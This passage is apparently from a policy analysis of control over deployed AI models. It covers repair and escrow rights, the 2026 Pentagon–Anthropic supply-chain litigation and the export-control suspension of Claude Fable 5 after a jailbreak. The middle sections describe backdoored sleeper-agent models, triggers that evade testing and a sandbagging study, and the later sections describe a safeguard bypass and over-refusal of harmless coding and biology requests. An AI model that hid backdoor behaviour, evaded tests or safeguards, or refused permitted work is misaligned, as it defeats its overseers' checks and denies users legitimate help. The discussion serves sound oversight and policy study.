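A bank whose hosted chatbot gives wrong answers about overdraft fees can itself rewrite the system prompt, supply the correct fees with each question, check answers before customers see them, or send such questions to a person. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a copy of the model that stays on the provider's servers.

These repairs leave the model itself unchanged. If the flaw is in the weights or in one of the provider's classifiers, the bank has to report it and wait. Unless the contract specifies otherwise, the provider decides whether to fix the flaw, and its next update could undo the bank's workaround.

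A large advantage of central control for customers is that the developer can fix a flaw for all of them at once. When Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Every user of the service received it, including those who had never heard of the flaw. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and customers could not choose the old version.

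Very large customers may be able to negotiate a say over such updates, which the Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required a bank's contracts for technology services that support critical functions to give the bank rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The bank must also have a plan for leaving the supplier. The Act does not entitle the bank to the model's weights or to a repair.

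### Escrow and step-in rights

Buyers of ordinary software have long worried that a supplier might go bankrupt or stop maintaining a product. One answer is *escrow*, in which the supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if an event listed in the contract occurs. A careful customer also pays the agent to check that the deposit is complete and produces working software.

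An AI deposit would have to include the weights as well as the code that runs them, along with the system prompt, the classifiers and enough documentation to operate it all. The supplier would have to renew the deposit with every update. Once the deposit was released, the customer would still need suitable chips and people who could run the model. To repair a flaw by retraining the model, it would also need a contractual right to do so.

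The event that triggers the release matters most. Bankruptcy is fairly easy to establish. A refusal to fix a serious flaw is harder, because the parties may disagree about whether the flaw is serious and whether the provider's solution is good enough. The contract would therefore need an independent expert who could decide quickly. A developer of a powerful model would also object that each deposit creates another place from which someone could steal the weights.

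A *step-in right* lets a customer, or a company it appoints, temporarily take over a service when the supplier fails. Such rights are familiar from outsourcing and infrastructure contracts. They would be hard to use on a shared AI service, because the machines that serve one customer also serve thousands of other businesses. They would be easier to use on a model running on equipment reserved for one customer.

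Escrow is routine for conventional software, and escrow companies have begun to offer it for AI models. No customer of a leading developer is publicly known to have obtained a model's weights through escrow or taken over its service. For the most powerful hosted models, escrow and customer takeover remain proposals.

### Repair exemptions for other products

American law gives owners of some other products more freedom to repair and change them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists exemptions that let people bypass software locks to diagnose, repair or modify cars, boats and farm machinery. Others let owners of smart televisions, voice assistants and routers run software of their choice on those devices. The 2024 decision that denied AI researchers an exemption added one for repairing commercial food equipment, according to MLex's *US Copyright Office concludes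 ninth triennial without granting exemption for AI research* (2024).

These exemptions work because the owner already has the machine and the copy of the software inside it, so the law only has to stop prohibiting the repair. A hosted customer such as the bank has neither. An exemption for AI repair would let the bank bypass the locks on a model, but the bank would still have no access to the other company's data centre where the model is kept. To help the bank, a law would have to require the provider to fix certain flaws by a deadline, for example, or to let an approved repairer work on the model.

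An exemption could help the owner of a robot or vehicle that contains its own AI model, but it would not require the manufacturer to supply tools or explain how the model works.

### Who benefits when outsiders can change a model

Publishing weights is the surest protection against a developer that hides a flaw. Researchers can examine the model without permission, demonstrate the flaw with evidence others can reproduce, and release a corrected version. Perplexity, for example, changed DeepSeek's R1 without DeepSeek's cooperation. A developer also cannot stop the research by closing researchers' accounts, or quietly change the model they are studying.

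The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. A repair protects only those who install it, and copies of the flawed version stay in use, but one person who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result can make the dangerous version available to everyone. When Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards on OpenAI's service, the company could still have deleted the altered model, whereas nobody can delete a copy that someone else holds privately.

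The case for open repair depends on what the model can do. If people are unlikely to do anything worse with an unguarded version than produce offensive text or spam, the benefits of open repair can easily outweigh the harm. Open repair is much harder to justify for a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, because one irreversible release could do more harm than many repairs would prevent.

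For models of that kind, outsiders could get some of the benefits without having their own copy. A developer could let approved researchers fine-tune a model on its servers, under supervision. The researchers could then expose a hidden ability, as the evaluators did in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging study, or show that a proposed repair works. A safe harbour could protect their right to publish what they find. The developer would still decide whether to apply the repair to the version its customers use.

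## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who can alter a deployed model

A business that rents a hosted model has reason to worry that the provider will change it without asking. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raised the same worry about Anthropic, claiming that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The department made this claim even though it ran Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach. On 3 March it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

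Two courts have since reached different results under different statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of 27 August 2026.

### The contract and the two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

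Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's new platform, GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

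Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met him on 24 February. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

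Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws with similar wording:

| | Section 3252 (title 10) | Section 4713 (title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
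| What they may do | sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |

### How a version of Claude reaches a military system

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described the process in a written declaration, and the department did not dispute his account:

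1. Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the department or to a main defence contractor.
2. The department and outside cloud companies run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses.
3. Anthropic answers feedback and requests from the department, but it neither runs nor supervises the evaluation.
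4. The department decides whether to approve the model for operational use.
5. The approved model then runs unchanged. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests. Only Anthropic can produce that replacement, but the department alone decides whether to allow it onto its systems and can refuse a change it does not want. If the department finds a flaw in Claude during an operation, however, it has to work around the flaw in its own software or stop using the model until a replacement passes the tests.

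Judge Lin does not discuss in her order whether the department could go back to an earlier version of Claude or do its own retraining. Since each version is a complete model, the department could presumably return to an old one if it or its cloud provider had kept the files and the contract allowed it. A customer that fears a bad update would be wise to secure the files and the permission in advance. Retraining would require the right to modify the model as well as a copy of it.

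The evidence about shutdown concerns only Anthropic. A cloud company that hosts the model can presumably stop the machines running it, but the department did not base its case on that possibility.

### Four kinds of vendor control

The department's argument mixed several ways a supplier might keep control of a model after delivery. They should be considered separately because the evidence for each is very different.

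| Kind of control | How it works | What the court record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual limit | the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | existed for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare |
| Trained refusals | the model itself declines a task | existed in some form; how far they covered the two excluded uses is unclear |
| Control over future versions | the supplier decides how to train the next model | existed, subject to the department's tests and approval |
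| Remote switch | the supplier disables or alters a running copy | no evidence that one existed |

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contractual limit. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company might never have found out if the department had used Claude for mass surveillance.

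Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, nevertheless described the limit as an "operational veto". He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander who followed that rule could lose valuable time. But if nobody called, a contractual limit alone could not stop the software from working.

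Trained refusals are different, because they stay in the weights wherever the model runs. The customer cannot waive them by amending a contract, and a refusal could come at a bad moment. The department cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model, and safeguards designed for the public got in the way of its work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought anyone had acted maliciously.

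The two courts described Claude's restrictions differently. Lin called the usage policy for defence work purely contractual. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent some tasks. Both could be right if the trained restrictions covered other tasks, or if training made Claude more likely to refuse the two excluded uses without reliably preventing them.

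The department changed its position on the risk of a remote shutdown during the case. In his memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during warfighting, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. By the summary judgment stage, the government said that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

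### What Judge Lin decided, and what she left to the department

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused section 3252. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

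Lin found that the government had given no reason to expect Anthropic to sabotage a future model, though she did not find that the company would be unable to hide something in one. The government had offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a weakness introduced by Anthropic, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. That left only the department's distrust of Anthropic, which she thought came from the company's public statements. In her view, section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

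The government's own conduct also counted against it. Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat on 2 March. Two days later, he emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He was negotiating with Anthropic while writing the risk assessment, which the department's rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth did not explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, although he was required to. In the following weeks, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos Preview in several sensitive areas.

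Lin left the department free to choose its AI supplier. It can lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, remove Claude from its systems and refuse the next version. It does not have to prove that Claude is dangerous to stop buying it. Her ruling prevents the government from using section 3252 to label Anthropic a threat, and from punishing the company in its business with other agencies and private customers.

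Lin wrote that the department had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, and that the company could easily have corrected the mistake. Hegseth announced the designation before giving it a chance to do so. A short exchange of documents beforehand might have resolved the allegation about a remote switch, leaving the two sides to argue about refusals and updates.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

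In the section 4713 case, however, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military AI supplies during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

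On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains restrictions into the model. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority thought "sabotage" required a bad motive but "manipulates" did not. Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions and did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other statute. But ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he found it reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract.

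Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

For the majority, a restriction that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the department could test for, was enough, even without a back door or a remote switch. This makes the ruling easier to defend on the facts, but it also makes the statute very broad, because every developer uses training to shape what its model will and won't do. If that is manipulation, the other requirements of section 4713 must provide most of the limits on the power, such as the need to show that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

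Anthropic made a similar objection when it asked the court to reconsider on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports from the petition that the majority also excused procedural failings because a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that the risk assessment rested on a basic technical misunderstanding, although Hegseth might well have acted on the refusals alone.

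On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in department work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### Could anyone show that a model hides nothing?

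Even a model with no connection to its developer could contain a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger might be a date, a phrase or the name of a place, and it could appear in the customer's own data, so the developer would not need to log in to activate it.

Researchers at Anthropic have built such models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the model against prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes made it better at recognising the real trigger, so it looked safer than it was. The experiment provides little evidence about how often such behaviour would arise by accident, because the researchers planted it deliberately,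 but the department said it feared deliberate planting.

Tests with realistic prompts, like the department's, are good at finding common failures. If a hidden behaviour appears on a fraction *p* of ordinary prompts, evaluators who try *n* of them at random have a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of never seeing it. If 10,000 prompts produce no failure, the evaluators can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.03%. But with the same number of prompts, they would have about a 99% chance of missing a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million.

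Even that calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. A saboteur would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor whose trigger contains a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only send inputs to the altered model cannot feasibly find one on which it behaves differently from the original. The proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and nobody has shown that a supplier has done this to Claude. But it means that nobody can promise, as a general rule, that enough questions will expose every backdoor.

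Access to the weights would help, because it allows inspectors to probe a model's activations. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that such probes could detect with high accuracy when one of these artificial sleeper agents was about to misbehave. But a real saboteur might train a model to evade the probes, and a probe that works on one planted behaviour may miss another.

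Training records could help even more. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), four teams tried to identify a hidden objective that an Anthropic model had learned. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The department would therefore learn more from the data and code that produced Claude than from prompting it again, though Anthropic would have to reveal trade secrets.

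Comparing hashes would catch a model swapped after testing, but not a backdoor already present in the approved version. Comparing the old and new versions' answers could expose a poisoned update if the old version was sound and the prompts included the trigger.

All this evidence can make a hidden behaviour seem less likely, but it can't prove that none exists, so the department has to limit the damage a bad model could do. It can give the model only the permissions a task needs, have people check important outputs and keep another supplier's model ready to use. These precautions work just as well against a mistake in training, which may be more likely than sabotage.

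### How much the department can demand

A military customer has good reason to be strict about refusals. Soldiers may depend on a model in situations that no test anticipated, when they can't wait for the company to retrain it. Anthropic told the department that removing limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values", so it was fair to ask whether those values would influence the next version. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and filed a brief on the department's side. His argument doesn't depend on Anthropic acting in bad faith, because the department doesn't need to suspect sabotage to prefer a supplier without such limits.

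Anthropic can answer that it disclosed its limits before the department relied on them in a new contract, and offered an orderly exit when the two sides could not agree. It gave up technical control of the delivered model and let others test it. The department had used Claude under the same two exclusions without identifying a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth wanted to keep using it for up to six months after calling the company a danger. If the department needed something Anthropic would not support, it could buy another model. Under the designations, Anthropic stood to lose its reputation and billions of dollars in revenue, as well as the contract.

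The department has a sound reason to change supplier over refusals, and Lin's ruling lets it do so. Its argument about hidden behaviour is much weaker as a case against Anthropic in particular. The government told the court that the company might secretly alter a model regardless of the department's rights under the contract. Another developer could do the same after agreeing to "all lawful uses", so the department would need the same access to that developer's weights and training records before it could trust that model more than Claude.

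## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not stop private customers from using Claude. On 12 June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and by that night nobody could use either model. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

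Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own announcements give the main dates, with times in US Eastern time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
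| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

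### Who told whom first

Anthropic apparently heard about the flaw before the government did. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while testing the new model and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models.

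This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. The company said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the warning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely. At least five other companies also contacted officials, but Axios does not name them, so outsiders can't judge whether their motives were commercial.

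The government already knew a good deal about Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Axios' source said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and officials had not objected.

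The two sides also disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's source said the first call came at 1 pm and that officials gave no details beyond a "national security threat". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). But a source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

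Both could be roughly true. Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials asked, and probably could not have repaired it in 90 minutes. The repaired version came back 19 days later, although negotiations took up some of that time. On the government's timetable, Anthropic could in practice only withdraw the model or wait for an order.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, and Nolan notes that the evidence for the suspicion is unclear. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials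 had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China.

These suspicions could explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a fear that the wrong organisations had access would be a reason to withdraw it. A way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from vetted partners, because they were supposed to have its hacking abilities.

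### How an export rule became a shutdown

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

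The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, applied the requirement "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times (2026). Anthropic could apply for licences through a government website, and the rule would last until the Commerce Department revised or withdrew it, according to Cyber Security News in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

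The rule applied even inside the United States. Under what is called a *deemed export*, giving a foreign national access on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country, according to the law firm Steptoe. A French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Paris did. American citizens could still lawfully use both models.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that people sign up with an email address, without stating their nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, but it is easy to disguise and does not reveal citizenship. Business customers make this harder. If a bank's chatbot ran on Fable 5, Anthropic would receive requests from the bank's software and would not know the citizenship of the person typing.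 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that the controls might cover such indirect use too.

The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a system for checking passports. The company disabled both models for everyone and left its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, running. In CSET's scheme for emergency stops, Anthropic was the intervention owner, and it could have taken a narrower step, such as tightening a classifier. But an export licence controls who receives something, so it gave officials no direct way to order the company to disable one capability.

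The partial approval of 26 June avoided the nationality problem by naming organisations. Lutnick exempted the listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

The law probably does not extend this far. Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, and Mayer Brown notes that under Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence users also applies only to particular countries, but the letter covered Canada as well as China. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told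 Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

The department's best answer is that Congress gave it broad export powers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that these powers look broad enough at first glance but considers their application to hosted AI unsettled. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, while Anthropic negotiated.

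### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

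If these results are right, attackers could still do everything Amazon had demonstrated after Fable 5 went offline. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do, and someone who spent longer on the same method might have got it to do more. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's stronger model, while Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. A neutral team could have tested these claims by using the method on tasks that weaker models fail.

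Neither Amazon's report nor the government's assessment was public, so most outsiders had to choose whom to believe. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". But a White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which cited Politico. That may mean only that the bypass worked, which Anthropic accepted; the dispute was about how much harm it could do.

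### The safety margin

Anthropic's main argument that the flaw was minor depends on where it had set Fable 5's classifiers. Some requests about software are clearly harmless, and some are clearly dangerous, such as chaining several exploits into an attack. Many are ambiguous, because defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic set the classifiers to block the dangerous and ambiguous requests, and also some that were probably harmless. It calls this last group the *safety margin*, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

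A wide margin annoys users with legitimate work, but it means that someone can get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic divides jailbreaks accordingly:

| Type | What the user can reach |
|---|---|
| Minor | probably harmless tasks in the margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones |
| Narrow harmful | one specific dangerous behaviour |
| Universal | a whole class of dangerous behaviours |

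At the end of June, Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. It is reasonable to judge safeguards by the possible damage and not just by whether a filter failed. The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic also decided which tasks were harmless enough to count as part of the margin.

Anthropic reports that the classifier it added in response misses Amazon's technique less than 1% of the time, and when it does, the model's answer may be too vague to help an attacker. If those answers were useful, attackers might still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may attract attention. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can study jailbreaks.

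The drawback was more false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the relaunch, users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report without any bypass. The repair fixed the flaw that had worried officials, but if Anthropic is right, it did little to reduce the danger from the tasks Amazon had demonstrated.

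The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the original and the repaired safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that includes the original ones, the department forced a model offline over safeguards that its own specialists rated highly.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

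Developers and officials had no agreed way to decide how serious the flaw was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since started to draft a severity scale with four criteria. Amazon's finding might score as follows:

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools | Low on Anthropic's tests; high if officials were right that it opened Mythos-level abilities |
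| Breadth | The method works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low, though Anthropic's account covers only a few vulnerabilities and one exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Uncertain; Anthropic called the bypass relatively simple, but the vulnerabilities were minor |
| Discoverability | Others can easily obtain the method | Moderate or high, since researchers found it within days of the release |

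Anthropic's argument that the bypass was simple supports a low score for capability gain on this scale, because other models could do the same things, but it also suggests a higher score for ease and discoverability.

The result therefore depends on how the scores are combined, which Anthropic did not specify in its June proposal. If each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and the jailbreak scores 0, 1, 3 and 2, adding the scores gives 6 out of 12, a middling result. Multiplying them gives zero, which makes more sense here because a method that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is not dangerous, however easy it is to find. A good scale would give capability gain enough weight that a zero on that criterion keeps the overall score low.

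Such a scale would have shown the two sides that their disagreement was about capability gain. To settle it, they would also have had to accept an independent scorer.

### Notice, evidence and appeal

Anthropic says it had four hours and 21 minutes between the first call and the directive. If the official who spoke to Axios is right, it had several hours more. Either is very short notice for withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users, although it might be enough if an attack were under way, which nobody has publicly claimed.

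The directive cited a legal risk that the models could reach foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic said the document gave no specific details of the concern. Officials described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. Anthropic had seen a report it believed was the basis of the order and had to prepare its defence on that assumption.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that this type of letter did not require one. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to CAISI.

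In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked questions that Anthropic had needed answered on 12 June: when officials had first contacted the company, whether they had given it the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what it would take to lift the controls, and who would decide.

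Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the department that had issued the order would decide whether to grant it. Anthropic could also sue, and a court could rule on whether the order was lawful, but probably too late to shorten the shutdown. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin's temporary block came 23 days after the designation, while the export controls lasted only 18 days. Negotiation was faster, but Anthropic had to bargain with officials who could keep its best models offline for as long as they liked.

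Customers, who received no warning and had no part in the talks, had even less recourse. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that their contracts may not provide a remedy for an 18-day suspension, because it is longer than the outages that service credits usually cover and shorter than the failures that let a customer terminate. Foreign users also discovered how much they depended on decisions in Washington. Nolan quotes politicians in France and Britain who called for their countries to develop AI that a foreign government could not switch off.

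### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments, according to DW. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The company's own announcement went into more detail:

- Government testers will get early access to new models relevant to national security and to their safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
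- Besides reporting significant jailbreaks and joining the federal clearinghouse, Anthropic will tell officials about patterns of misuse and give them its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and give officials a significant amount of computing power for testing and research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

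Anthropic was already doing some of this. Early testing is probably the most valuable part, since officials could object before customers rely on a model. But government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that did not prevent the June order. Early access will help only if the officials who can stop a model consider what the testers find.

The government promised much less in return. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret, so outsiders would struggle to judge a claim that the company had broken them.

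Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models and set up a voluntary process for testing them before release. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request. After a US order had taken Fable 5 offline, a developer would find it hard to treat such a request as optional.

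### Was the order justified?

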